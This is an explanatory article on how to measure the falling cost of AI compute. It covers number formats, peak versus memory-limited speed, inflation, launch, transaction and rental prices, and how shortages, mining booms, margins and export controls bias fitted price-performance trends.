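# Measuring the falling cost of AI compute when prices are distorted by shortages, mining demand and export controls

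## What the price of AI compute means

Compute usually means the arithmetic that computers do to train and run artificial intelligence models. Its price largely determines how big a model a given budget can train. Specialised chips do nearly all of this work, and although the leading ones cost more with each generation, they also do more per dollar. Analysts disagree about how fast that improvement is. In 2022 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, collected earlier estimates for graphics chips, which put the time for computation per dollar to double at anywhere from 1.5 to 4.4 years. The estimates differ partly because analysts measure both computation and its price in different ways.

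### Chips and FLOP/s per dollar

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does many calculations at once. Engineers developed GPUs to draw images on screens, and AI researchers adopted them because neural networks need the same kind of parallel arithmetic. An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is any processor specialised for that arithmetic, whether or not it derives from a graphics chip. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs are the best-known examples, and the relevant ones here are the P100 (2016), A100 (2020), H100 (2022) and B200 (2024). Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium are also accelerators. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), the top five designers had together delivered about 20 million of these chips by the end of 2025. Nvidia's chips made up about half of that number and about two-thirds of the total computing capacity.

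Chip makers quote speed in floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s, where an operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal points. Price-performance, in FLOP/s per dollar, is a chip's peak speed divided by its price. The A100 had a release price of $15,000 and a peak speed of 19 trillion FLOP/s on 32-bit numbers, so it offered about 1.3 billion FLOP/s per dollar.

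### Number formats

That answer depends heavily on the choice of 32-bit numbers. A computer stores each number in a fixed count of bits, and longer formats are more precise but need more storage and circuitry. Neural networks work surprisingly well with imprecise numbers, so developers have moved from 32 bits to 16 and then towards 8 or 4. Halving the length of the numbers roughly doubles a chip's speed. Since 2017 accelerators have also included tensor cores, circuits built for multiplying large grids of numbers, which makes up most of the computation in AI work.

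The published specifications of the A100, which Epoch AI lists in its hardware database, show how far the choice moves the result for one chip at one price:

| Number format | Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | Operations per second per dollar at $15,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, ordinary circuits | 19 | 1.3 billion |
| 32-bit, tensor cores (TF32) | 160 | 11 billion |
| 16-bit, tensor cores | 310 | 21 billion |
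| 8-bit integers | 620 | 41 billion |

The figure in the last row is 33 times the figure in the first. The average gap across many chips is smaller. Epoch AI estimates that 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores is about 11 times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and 8-bit about 13 times as fast.

The measured gain in performance per dollar between chip generations can depend heavily on the number format. The P100 cost $5,700 in 2016 and the H100 cost $34,000 in 2022, about six times as much. The H100 is also about six times as fast on ordinary 32-bit numbers, so by that measure performance per dollar barely changed, before adjusting for inflation. Epoch AI estimates that the H100 provides seventeen times the computation per dollar, but a gain that large appears only when its speed is measured on shorter numbers. The second figure is more relevant to training, since hardly anyone now trains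 a large model entirely in 32-bit. Widely used charts still use the older measure. For example, Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) plots 32-bit speed, with a warning that modern training typically uses faster, lower-precision arithmetic.

Developers take years to learn to use a new number format, so a measure that credits a chip with the speed of its fastest format on the day of release counts a gain that most buyers will get later. According to Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025), 16-bit formats reached half of new models by about the third year and became the default within five. On the same pattern, 8-bit training would become standard around 2028.

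One way around this is to multiply operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. A chip's total processing performance is the highest result across the formats it supports, measured in bit-operations per second. The A100 can do 310 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers or 620 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Both come to about 5,000 trillion bit-operations per second, so halving the length of the numbers doesn't by itself raise the result. Some recent price-performance figures use this unit and many older ones use 32-bit FLOP/s, so the two sets can't be compared directly.

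The number format may affect the long-run trend in price-performance less than it affects the level. Bergal's 2019 estimates, as tabulated by Epoch AI, gave doubling times of 4.4 years for 32-bit, 3.0 years for 16-bit, and 1.8 years for 16-bit with a combined multiply-and-add instruction. But Epoch AI's 2022 study of GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 found doubling times of about 2.5 years for 32-bit and 2.3 years for 16-bit, a difference well within statistical noise.

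### Peak speed and actual speed

All of these are peak speeds, which assume that every arithmetic circuit is always busy. In practice the circuits often sit idle until data arrives from memory or from other chips. The standard way to estimate the loss is the roofline model, which the survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) uses throughout. In this model, a chip's attainable speed is either its peak speed or its memory bandwidth (bytes delivered per second) multiplied by the operations that the program performs on each byte, whichever is smaller.

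The A100's memory delivers 1.6 trillion bytes a second, so a program must do about 194 operations on every byte it fetches to keep the 16-bit circuits fully busy. Reading a long prompt can come close to that, because the chip processes all the words in parallel and reuses the same data many times. But a language model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch the model's weights, the stored numbers that make up the model. If the chip serves one user, each two-byte weight is used in one multiplication and one addition before it has to be fetched again for the next token. That is about one operation per byte, which limits the A100 to some 1.6 trillion operations a second, or half of one percent of its peak. Operators recover much of the loss by serving many users at once, who share each fetch of the weights, but each user's conversation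 also needs its own store of intermediate results. Patel and Singh conclude that writing replies stays limited by memory however many users share the chip.

The gap between peak and actual speed affects the price trend because actual speed has not stayed a constant fraction of peak speed. *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that over twenty years the peak speed of server hardware grew 3-fold every two years, while memory bandwidth grew 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of the links between chips 1.4-fold. In total, peak speed rose 60,000-fold, memory bandwidth 100-fold and link bandwidth 30-fold. The paper also compared two language models of nearly the same size and operation count on the same processor. GPT-2, which generates text one token at a time, took much longer than BERT-Base, which processes its whole input in one pass. A long trend in peak FLOP/s per dollar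 therefore overstates what buyers gained on any work limited by memory.

In one recent year, however, peak compute understated the improvement per dollar for running AI agents. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports a November 2026 estimate that the world's capacity to run agents, taking memory and communication between chips into account, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while peak 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Both figures describe the same chips, bought with the same money.

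### Inflation and growth rates

Analysts who compare chip prices across years usually restate them in one year's dollars, because inflation changes what a dollar buys. The standard tool is the US consumer price index (CPI), which tracks the cost of things households buy, such as food and rent. Our World in Data argues that the CPI suits its AI series because it captures opportunity cost, meaning what else the same money could have bought. An index of chip prices would be unsuitable because it would remove the fall in price that the analyst wants to measure.

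Adjusting for inflation makes progress look faster, because it raises the price of old chips relative to new ones. The adjustment matters little for fast trends but a good deal for slow ones. Epoch AI estimates that the performance an average dollar of AI chip spending buys has grown 49% a year since 2023 in constant dollars and 45% without the adjustment, which correspond to doubling times of 1.7 and 1.9 years. With the same inflation, just under 3% a year, a series that doubles every 4.4 years in constant dollars would take about 5.3 years to double without the adjustment.

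Sources report the same trend in several forms, so comparing them requires conversion. If g is the yearly growth factor, growth of 49% a year means g = 1.49. The doubling time is ln 2 / ln g, here 0.693 / 0.399, or 1.7 years. The number of orders of magnitude (factors of ten, abbreviated OOMs) gained per year is the base-10 logarithm of g, here 0.17. The time for a tenfold gain is one divided by that, or 5.8 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives the first three forms side by side for this trend. If performance per dollar rises 49% a year, the price of a fixed amount of performance falls 33% a year (1 / 1.49 = 0.67), not 49%.

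Modest differences in these growth rates have large effects over time. If the computation a dollar buys grows 49% a year, it will be 54 times as much after a decade. If it doubles every 2.5 years, it will be 16 times as much, and if it doubles every 4.4 years, about five times.

### Production cost, purchase price and rental rate

"The price of a chip" can mean at least three amounts. Production cost is what the maker spends to have one more chip built. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* lists high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, as the largest item, at $2,900. Joining the parts into one package costs $1,100, packages that fail testing add about $1,000, and the processor itself costs $900. The total of around $6,400 leaves out research and development, software, networking and Nvidia's profit.

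The purchase price of a B200 is reportedly $30,000 to $40,000, which leaves Nvidia a margin of around 80%. The H100 has a similar gap between manufacturing cost and price. TechRadar reported an analyst estimate that it cost $3,320 to make, at a time when analysts put its peak selling price between $25,000 and $40,000. With margins this wide, Nvidia can raise or cut the purchase price substantially without any change in the technology.

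A purchase price can be a launch price or a transaction price. The launch price is the one the maker announces, or catalogues and news reports list, when the chip comes out. The transaction price is what a buyer actually paid after a discount or a reseller's markup. Epoch AI's hardware database lists a release price of $34,000 for the H100, while the group estimates that buyers paid $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 by 2025.

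The rental rate is what a cloud provider, a company that owns the chips and sells time on them, charges per chip per hour. Spheron, one such provider, posted $2.98 an hour for an H100 in September 2026. A year of uninterrupted use at that rate comes to about $26,000, the same as the 2025 purchase price. Buying saves less than this comparison suggests, because the rent also covers the server, electricity, cooling, the building, hours when nobody rents the chip, and the provider's profit. The two prices also come in different units. A rental rate gives operations per dollar. At its 16-bit peak, the H100 does roughly 1.2 billion billion operations for each dollar of rent. A purchase price gives operations *per second* per dollar, and converting between the two requires assuming how many years the chip will run and how busy it will be. Rental and purchase trends agree only if the chip's lifespan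 and usage, the running costs and the provider's margin all hold steady.

Shocks affect production cost, purchase price and rent differently. In a cryptocurrency mining boom, miners bid against gamers and researchers for graphics cards, so resale prices climb far above launch prices while the cost of making a card barely changes. In a shortage, such as the one in high-bandwidth memory that began in 2025, production cost rises somewhat, but purchase prices and rents can rise much further, or the seller keeps its posted price and customers queue. An export control doesn't change production cost but splits the market. By Epoch AI's figures, the H20, which Nvidia sold to China under American restrictions, offered about a third of the performance per dollar of the H100 that customers elsewhere were buying in 2024.

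In the first two cases, buyers pay a scarcity premium, the part of a price that exists only because supply cannot meet demand. This temporary premium does not show how quickly chips are improving, but it is included in the prices analysts use to estimate that rate. Analysts therefore need to know which price series gives a reliable trend through such episodes, and whether the choice much affects forecasts of AI progress that use the price of compute as an input.

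## How a temporary price shock changes a fitted trend

How much a scarcity premium distorts a trend depends on the size of the premium, when it occurs, and how many years the data cover. Analysts usually estimate a doubling time by least squares. They plot the logarithm of price per unit of performance against time and fit the straight line that minimises the sum of squared vertical distances to the points. We can derive the error that a shock adds to the slope algebraically, without chip price data.

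### The error in a least-squares slope

Let y(t) be the log of price per unit of performance, in a window of data that runs from year 0 to year T. Suppose that

y(t) = a − bt + s(t)

where b is the true yearly rate of decline and s(t) is the shock. In normal times s is zero. When prices stand 50% above trend, s is ln 1.5, or 0.405. The true doubling time is ln 2 / b.

The least-squares slope weights each price by its distance in time from the middle of the window, T/2. If the prices are spread evenly over the window, the slope equals −b plus an error:

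error = (12 / T³) × ∫ (t − T/2) s(t) dt

For a markup of constant log height h over the last d years, the integral comes to hd(T − d)/2, so

error = 6hd(T − d) / T³ per year.

The error is positive, so the fitted line falls too slowly and the estimated doubling time is too long. Suppose the true doubling time is 2.5 years (b = 0.277) and prices carry a 50% markup in the last two years of a ten-year window. The error is then 6 × 0.405 × 2 × 8 / 1,000 = 0.039, so the fitted rate is 0.238 and the estimated doubling time is about 2.9 years. If the same markup applies in the last year of a three-year window, the error is 0.180, the fitted rate is 0.097 and the estimated doubling time is about 7.1 years.

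| Window | When prices are 50% too high | Error in yearly slope | Estimated doubling time (true value 2.5 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | last year | +0.180 | 7.1 years |
| 10 years | last 2 years | +0.039 | 2.9 years |
| 10 years | last 5 years | +0.061 | 3.2 years |
| 10 years | middle 2 years | 0 | 2.5 years |
| 10 years | first 2 years | −0.039 | 2.2 years |
| 20 years | last 2 years | +0.011 | 2.6 years |

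A shock centred in the window does not change the slope, because its effects before and after the midpoint cancel out. It does raise the whole line, by about 8% in the ten-year case, so a price forecast would still be too high. A shock at the start of the window makes progress look faster. An analyst who refits a ten-year line every year would therefore see the same mining boom first as a slowdown and, eight years later, as an acceleration.

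A temporary price shock causes an error of 12A(c − T/2)/T³ in the fitted trend, where T is the length of the data window, A is the total markup (log height added up over its duration) and c is the date of the markup's centre of mass, measured from the start of the window. The shock's shape matters only through A and c. For a brief shock at the end of the data, the error is roughly proportional to 1/T², so a longer window reduces it quickly. Epoch AI's estimate of 49% growth a year uses a three-year window, in which a 10% markup confined to the final year would make true growth of 55% look like 49%.

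Solar panel prices rose from 2004 to 2006, after decades of decline, when makers of crystalline silicon panels ran short of purified silicon. In *Accuracy of Progress Ratios Determined From Experience Curves*, van Sark, Alsema and colleagues (2008) measured the effect on the progress ratio, the fraction to which the price falls each time cumulative output doubles. They plotted price against output instead of time, but a late shock flattens the fitted line in the same way. The ratio was 0.794 over 1976–2006, a fall of about 21% per doubling, but 0.884 in the latest ten-year window, a fall of about 12%. Windows of 15 and 20 years gave steadier results.

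The ten-year estimate differed from the long-run figure by 0.090, about four times its reported margin of error of ±0.022. Such margins are calculated from the scatter of points around the fitted line, assuming that each deviation is independent of the next. But a shortage raises several neighbouring prices together, which tilts the line towards them.

### Markups, margins and queues

The formula assumes a temporary markup, in which prices rise above trend and later return to it. More data removes this distortion. A lasting rise in the seller's profit margin looks identical at first, but the price never returns to the earlier trend. The table shows both cases starting in year 8 of a series, with the same 50% rise and the same true doubling time of 2.5 years.

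| Length of series | Estimate if the markup ends after 2 years | Estimate if the higher margin lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2.9 years | 2.9 years |
| 13 years | 2.6 years | 3.0 years |
| 16 years | 2.5 years | 2.9 years |
| 20 years | 2.5 years | 2.8 years |

With a lasting change, the error grows at first because the step moves towards the middle of the window, where it distorts the fitted line most. *Evidence on Slowing Progress in Longevity* (2026) derives the same result for any series built up from yearly gains. A one-off deviation in a yearly gain distorts the fitted line most in the middle of the sample and least near either end. A longer window dilutes the effect of a lasting change in margin but takes decades to remove it.

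Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the goods sold, so price equals cost divided by one minus the margin. A seller that goes from a 50% margin to 75% doubles its price at unchanged cost. That increase belongs in any account of what buyers paid for compute, but not in a forecast that extends the fitted slope, because a margin can rise only so far and the fitted yearly rate includes the single rise as if it would recur.

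A constant profit margin, however high, does not change the slope of the fitted trend. Nvidia's company-wide gross margin was 74.6% in the quarter to October 2024 and 73.4% a year later, according to Nvidia (2025). Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) gives 74.8% for the quarter to October 2026. At constant cost, the largest difference between these margins would change prices by less than 6%. High margins therefore lower the level of price-performance, but on these figures they had little effect on its trend between late 2024 and late 2026.

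Margins can also collapse. *Cost- and Price Dynamics of Solar PV Modules* (Reichelstein and Sahoo, 2015) used the quarterly accounts of ten panel makers to estimate their production costs and the price at which a competitive industry would break even. At the end of 2012 that price was $1.19 per watt, but panels sold for about $0.80 because manufacturers had built too many factories. On a log scale, this discount is almost exactly as large as the 50% markup in the worked example. Panel prices had also been above their long-run trend in 2008 and 2009, during the silicon shortage. A line fitted from 2008 to 2013 would therefore start with a markup and end with a discount, and both would exaggerate how fast costs fell.

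Rationing is harder to deal with because the posted price doesn't respond to the shortage. Buyers wait or go without, as happened when cloud providers' rental capacity sold out in 2026. If the posted price stays on its old path, the fitted slope may be a good estimate of the long-run trend, but it overstates how much compute a buyer could get that year. More data on posted prices can't correct this, so the analyst needs other data, such as resale prices, waiting times or the number of chips delivered. Rationing can also create a composition effect: if sold-out products disappear from the listings, the average price changes because the remaining products are different.

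### The usual corrections

The simplest correction is to drop the shock years. In the worked example this recovers the true 2.5 years exactly, but only because the example has no other noise. Real prices are noisy, and the amount of information about the slope grows with the cube of the window's length. Dropping two years of ten loses about half of that information, and dropping one year of three loses 70%.

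Dropping the distorted years worked well for solar panels. When van Sark and colleagues gave recent prices more weight than old ones, because they considered recent data more reliable, the progress ratio rose to 0.898. Leaving 2003–2006 out of that fit, which still had 27 earlier years of data, lowered the ratio to 0.789, close to the long-run figure.

AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) fitted a trend to retail prices of graphics cards from 2011 to early 2020 and found that 32-bit performance took about 17 years to become ten times cheaper. Ending the data at the close of 2016, before the 2017 mining boom, gave about 16 years. The group concluded that the boom had not distorted its trend much, which is reasonable for a nine-year window. Its 16-bit prices began only in 2015, so the same cutoff left two years of data. For those two years it reports both a price fall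 of 14% a year and a tenfold fall in about 8 years. These can't both be right, because a tenfold fall would take about 15 years at 14% a year.

Dropping the shock years gives a misleading forecast even where it gives a sound slope. *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* (Lenza and Primiceri, 2022) studied this problem in models that predict several economic series from their past values. It found that leaving out the extreme months of the pandemic may be acceptable for estimating the model's parameters but is inappropriate for forecasting, because it may understate uncertainty. The same reasoning applies to chips, because shortages are part of the market's history and a forecast made only from calm years leaves out the possibility of more.

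Another correction keeps the shock years and adds a dummy variable, which equals one during the shock and zero otherwise, so that the regression estimates the size of the markup along with the slope. A separate dummy for every shock year gives the same slope as dropping those years. A single dummy for the whole shock retains a little more information, but it assumes that the markup was constant.

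The analyst also has to choose the shape of the dummy. Eurostat's *Guidance on time series treatment in the context of the COVID-19 crisis* (2020) describes three: an outlier that affects one observation, a transitory change that fades, and a level shift that stays. It notes that a major change at the end of a series looks at first like a one-off outlier, and that statisticians need further observations before they can reclassify it. Treating it as a one-off in the meantime assumes that the trend is unaffected, which is the point in dispute.

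Software can search for such shocks automatically. *Joint Estimation of Model Parameters and Outlier Effects in Time Series* (Chen and Liu, 1993) describes a procedure that repeatedly detects outliers, adjusts for them and re-estimates the model. Shocks are harder to detect in computer hardware because its prices vary a lot even in ordinary years. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) uses cost histories for dozens of technologies and finds that the faster a technology improves, the more its yearly changes vary. The fitted relationship implies that a technology that doubles its performance per dollar every 2.5 years would have yearly log changes with a standard deviation of about 0.23. A sudden 50% markup would then be 1.8 standard deviations, which many tests would not flag. For memory chips, where the standard deviation was 0.38, the same markup would be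 within the normal range of yearly changes.

Some analysts fit only the cheapest products, reasoning that a sensible buyer would choose them. AI Impacts divided its retail data into ten-day periods, discarded the lowest 5% of prices, which often came from a handful of cards on sale, and fitted its trend to the cheapest that remained. Fitting the cheapest products protects against a shock only if the shock spares them. Miners also look for cheap computation, so they may bid up the best-value cards first. A stricter version uses the lowest price reached so far, which can't rise, so a markup appears as a period with no progress. In the ten-year example, where every product carries the 50% markup for the last two years, this reduces the estimated doubling time only from 2.9 years to about 2.8.

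Smoothing prices with a centred moving average does not change the error that a temporary markup causes in the fitted slope, as long as the markup is not near either end of the data. The moving average spreads the markup over more months but preserves its total and its centre of mass, and the slope error depends only on those two quantities.

Smoothers that let the trend bend are least reliable at the end of the data, where a current shock falls. Economists have met this problem when estimating the output gap, the difference between an economy's output and its trend. Orphanides and van Norden (2002), in *The Unreliability of Output-Gap Estimates in Real Time*, found that later revisions to the estimated gap were about as large as the gap itself, mostly because the trend at the end of the sample was unreliable. According to Porcellotti (2024), the best-known smoother, the Hodrick–Prescott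 filter, has drawn the most criticism for this problem.

### Telling a shock from a change of trend

All these corrections assume that the analyst can recognise a shock while it is happening. Suppose performance per dollar had doubled every 2.5 years and then chips stopped improving. The price per unit of performance would stay flat, and after about 18 months it would be 50% above the old trend line, the same gap that a 50% markup would produce. A stall opens this gap gradually, while a markup can open it at once. But shortages also build up over months, and with only a few noisy prices per quarter, a stall and a markup are easy to confuse. Dropping the last 18 months of data would be right if the cause were a markup, but it would hide a real stall.

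Farmer and Lafond treat this as a choice between statistical models. A regression on time assumes that every deviation is transitory and that prices return to the line. In a random walk with drift, deviations accumulate because each year's price starts from the previous year's. The estimated drift is the average yearly change, so it depends only on the first and last prices in the window. A markup at the end of the window adds h/T to the drift. This lengthens a doubling time of 2.5 years to 2.9 in the ten-year example and 4.9 in the three-year one, where the regression gives 7.1. If prices have returned to trend by the end of the window, the error is zero.

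In tests on past data for 53 technologies, the random walk gave better forecasts on average than the regression, especially over short horizons. Most of the series, often only 15 or 20 points long, were much too short for a formal test of whether shocks fade or persist, and the series for AI accelerators are no longer than that.

Evidence from outside the price series usually settles whether a price shock is temporary. Van Sark and colleagues expected solar prices to rejoin their old path within a few years because the cause was a silicon shortage, suppliers would add capacity, and panel makers had meanwhile learned to use less silicon per watt. Reichelstein and Sahoo's later data bear this out, as prices were still above trend in 2009 but fell 40% in 2011 alone. For chips, the equivalent evidence would be production costs, factory expansion and sellers' margins.

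## Trends fitted to launch prices

Launch prices offer one way to keep a temporary markup out of a fitted trend. Each chip enters the data once, at its price on release, so a later mining boom or glut cannot change its record. Most published estimates of growth in FLOP/s per dollar rest on prices of this kind. The analyst lists a set of chips, divides each chip's peak speed by its launch price and fits a line by least squares:

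log₁₀(Pᵢ / pᵢ) = α + βtᵢ + εᵢ

Here Pᵢ is the peak speed of chip i, pᵢ its launch price, tᵢ its release date and εᵢ its distance from the line. The slope β is the growth in OOMs a year, and the doubling time is 0.301/β. Every chip counts equally, however many were sold. Speeds come from makers' datasheets. Prices are harder to find. Several of the estimates below use Epoch AI's hardware database, where some of the prices come from news coverage and archives of old prices.

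### Which chips go into the sample

Epoch AI published the best-known estimate in 2022. Its analysts merged a list of 223 Nvidia and AMD GPUs with another of 413 that also covered Intel. They removed duplicates, and they dropped GPUs released before 2006 because these predate general-purpose GPU computing and their speeds could not be checked against datasheets. That left 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Their 32-bit FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% interval of 2.24 to 2.72 years. Speed alone doubled every 2.31 years, so the price of a typical new GPU rose about 2% a year.

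The rounded figure of 2.5 years was widely repeated. It matched an assumption in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of AI timelines, and Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) still reported it more than two years after the study came out.

The doubling time differs for other selections from the same 470 chips. It was 2.07 years (1.54 to 3.13) for the 26 that researchers commonly used in machine learning, and 2.95 years (2.54 to 3.52) for the 57 that offered the most FLOP/s per dollar in each month.

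Selection alone can produce gaps of this size. The slope fitted to any subset of chips equals the market's slope plus the slope over time of the subset's distances above or below the market's trend line. A subset therefore seems to improve faster than the market whenever its later chips rank higher against the market than its earlier ones. The older machine-learning GPUs were middling value, while the latest were among the best. Epoch AI's analysts suspected that laboratories had spent more on better GPUs over time. A drift over ten years from chips of average value to chips with 1.7 times the average value would account for the whole difference between 2.46 and 2.07 years, without any faster progress in the chips themselves. The analysts therefore preferred 2.5 years, and they had no statistical reason to do otherwise because the interval for the 26 chips was wide.

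The best-value GPUs improved more slowly than the average GPU. Taken literally, the fitted lines imply that the average GPU improved 68-fold over fifteen years and the best GPU 34-fold, so the best GPU's lead halved. A buyer who always chose the best value would have seen the slower rate. A trend fitted to the best chips can also be unreliable when few chips qualify. Bergal's 1.8-year doubling time for 16-bit arithmetic came from nine data points, which Epoch AI's analysts considered too few to trust.

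A sample can also mix launch prices with rental prices. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) repeated the exercise with 33 AI chips and found a doubling time of 2.1 years (1.6 to 2.9), against 2.5 years for GPUs in general. Some of those chips, including Google's TPUs, were available only for rent, so they had no launch price. The paper estimated one from Google Cloud's rental price on 3 July 2023, assuming that 40% of the rent was profit and that the rest was equivalent to a purchase price spread over two years. This attaches a 2023 price to a chip's earlier release date. If the rent on an old chip had fallen since its launch, the chip would look like better value than it was when new, and the fitted line would be too flat.

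The set of GPUs in a chart can change even when the chart looks stable. In October 2025, Our World in Data included GPUs designed for machine learning and GPUs that developers had used to train notable AI models. By March 2026, it had narrowed the second group to GPUs used for models with more than a billion parameters. Under either rule, some chips are included because AI developers later chose to buy them, so a change in developers' preferences can look like a change in hardware.

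### Nvidia's data-centre GPUs from 2007 to 2025

Del Sozzo et al. (2026), of MIT's FutureTech research group, avoided much of this drift by studying a single product line. They collected specifications for 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs, from the C870 of 2007 to the B300 of 2025. They left out gaming cards because their graphics features have little to do with computing. Speeds are theoretical peaks, mostly from Nvidia's own documents, and prices are in release-year dollars. They fitted the same kind of exponential trend to the whole line and to a subset of 18 chips, made up of the fastest GPU with a known price from each year.

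| Measure | All data-centre GPUs: growth a year (doubling time) | Fastest GPU each year: growth a year (doubling time) |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 62% (1.43 years) | 69% (1.32 years) |
| 32-bit speed | 51% (1.67 years) | 58% (1.5 years) |
| Launch price | 15% (5.03 years) | 23% (3.39 years) |
| 16-bit speed per dollar | 41% (2.0 years) | 38% (2.2 years) |
| 32-bit speed per dollar | 31% (2.5 years) | 29% (2.8 years) |
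| Memory capacity per dollar | 9% (8.0 years) | 6% (12 years) |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar | 8% (9.2 years) | 6% (13 years) |

The two speed-per-dollar figures for the fastest GPUs come from dividing the growth in speed by the growth in price.

The study's headline doubling time of 1.43 years is for performance per chip. Rising launch prices offset more than a quarter of that growth (measured in logs), so 16-bit speed per dollar doubled only every two years. Prices rose faster still at the top of the range. Epoch AI finds a similar rise between two flagships, with Nvidia's GB300 costing about 5.5 times the P100's 2016 launch price in constant dollars, an increase of roughly 21% a year. So the fastest chips again improved more slowly per dollar than the line as a whole. "Fastest" here means the most speed per chip, whereas Epoch AI's top group in 2022 had the most speed per dollar.

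The gains were much smaller for work limited by memory bandwidth, which most operators need when a language model generates replies. Memory bandwidth per dollar grew by about 8% a year.

Del Sozzo et al. did not adjust prices for inflation, which affects comparisons with other studies. If general prices rose 2.5% a year, then in constant dollars 16-bit speed per dollar grew 44% a year, doubling every 1.9 years, and memory bandwidth per dollar grew about 10% a year.

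The per-dollar trends cover only the 68 of 102 GPUs with a known launch price. Those 68 look representative in speed. Their 16-bit speed grew 61.6% a year, calculated from their growth in price and in speed per dollar, against 62.3% for all 102. In Epoch AI's 2022 study, the speed trend across 1,848 GPUs likewise closely matched the trend across the 470 with prices. Neither comparison shows whether the missing prices followed the same trend as the known ones.

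### The arrival of tensor cores

The rates for speed exceed earlier ones mainly because of how Del Sozzo et al. treat tensor cores. They credit each GPU with the highest speed it can reach in a given format on any of its circuits. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, so the 16-bit series uses the 32-bit speed for those years. It switches to tensor cores in 2017, and the 32-bit series does so in 2020, when tensor cores gained a format close to 32-bit. Del Sozzo et al. pool ordinary circuits and tensor cores because a designer can fit more of one on a chip by giving up some of the other.

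The reported growth rates are higher when they include sparsity, a feature that lets tensor cores skip zeros. Sparsity doubles peak speed, but only when at least two of every four consecutive numbers are zero. With it, 16-bit speed per dollar grows 50% a year. Few buyers could use the feature all the time, so the 41% rate without sparsity is the safer figure.

Epoch AI instead keeps tensor formats as separate series. It found that 16-bit speed grew 36% a year and that tensor cores added a further gain. The formula for a price shock can also estimate the effect of this choice, because a lasting one-off gain tilts a fitted line as a lasting markup does, but in the opposite direction. Tensor cores arrived with about eight years left in Del Sozzo et al.'s 18-year series. Epoch AI's estimates of tensor cores' average advantage over ordinary 32-bit arithmetic range from 8-fold to 11-fold. A single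 gain of that size would lift a 36% trend to between 61% and 66%, and Del Sozzo et al.'s pooled trend is 62%. The match is partly luck, since the samples also differ. Del Sozzo et al. point out that Epoch AI's sample covers about 170 devices of many kinds.

The two sets of estimates are much closer for performance per dollar. Del Sozzo et al. estimate growth of 41% a year for 16-bit arithmetic, compared with Epoch AI's 30%. For 32-bit arithmetic the estimates are 31% and 30%, even though 32-bit speed grew 51% a year among Nvidia's data-centre GPUs and 28% among AI chips in general. Prices also rose much faster for the Nvidia GPUs.

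An earlier estimate by Martin Baily and colleagues also agrees better than it first appears to, because it implies that speed per dollar rose by about 30% a year. They reported that the price of a unit of 32-bit speed fell about 24% a year across gaming, workstation and data-centre GPUs. That is equivalent to a 32% yearly rise in speed per dollar, or 27% if their figure is a log rate, as its components suggest (23% growth in speed and a 1% fall in price).

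A 30% yearly rise in performance per dollar is a slower trend than a 30% yearly fall in price per unit of speed. Rahman (2024), in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*, reported a 30% yearly rise for Epoch AI, which corresponds to a 23% yearly fall in price. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *To Store or To Regenerate?*, fitted a trend to Epoch AI's GPU price data to work out when regenerating an AI image becomes cheaper than keeping it on disk. Using each GPU's full 16-bit speed, including tensor cores, they found that the price per unit of speed fell about 30% a year. This corresponds to a 43% yearly rise in performance per dollar, close to Del Sozzo et al.'s 41%. When they used the speed at the lowest precision each GPU's tensor cores support, the price fell 41% a year, so performance per dollar doubled every 1.3 years.

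Their figures also show how much a single chip generation can affect the trend. The V100 of 2017, the first Nvidia GPU with tensor cores, cost $92 per trillion 16-bit operations a second. The B200 of 2024 cost $16. The price therefore fell 22% a year, and performance per dollar rose 28% a year. Starting one year earlier, with the P100 at about $300, changes the fall to 31% a year and the rise to 44%. The step from the P100 to the V100 therefore accounts for nearly all the difference between a 30% trend and a 40% trend.

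The gain from tensor cores belongs in a history of what buyers could get for their money. Extending the 41% trend into the future, however, assumes that gains as large will keep arriving about as often. The assumption has some support, because 8-bit and then 4-bit formats each brought another jump, and a series of one-off gains can look like a steady trend for a long time. But formats cannot shrink below one bit, and Del Sozzo et al. doubt that their own rates will last, since shorter formats and joining several pieces of silicon into one GPU may soon bring diminishing returns.

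The same problem explains the highest growth rate in circulation. According to Nvidia's version of "Huang's law", named after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, AI performance rose 1,000-fold from 2016 to 2024, or about 138% a year. This compares the P100's 19 trillion 16-bit operations a second with the B200's 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, a figure that includes gains from sparsity. Measured in bit-operations without sparsity, the gain is about 130-fold, or 84% a year, before adjusting for price.

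### What a launch price leaves out

A launch-price series records every change in price only if sellers keep each chip's price fixed throughout its life and change prices only by introducing new products, a practice called static pricing. Epoch AI estimates that buyers in 2025 paid about 24% less for an H100 than its launch price, and so got 31% more speed per dollar than the launch-price series shows for that chip. During a mining boom, graphics cards can instead sell for more than their launch prices, and AI Impacts has compared launch and resale prices to measure the difference.

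A constant percentage gap between launch prices and actual prices does not affect the slope of the trend, but a changing gap does. Suppose buyers paid the full launch price at the start of a decade, with discounts growing steadily to 20% by the end. A true doubling time of 2.3 years would then appear as 2.5 years. This error is modest for a long series, and smaller than the error many temporary shocks cause in retail prices. But it would persist if the discounts kept growing, and it could not be detected from launch prices alone.

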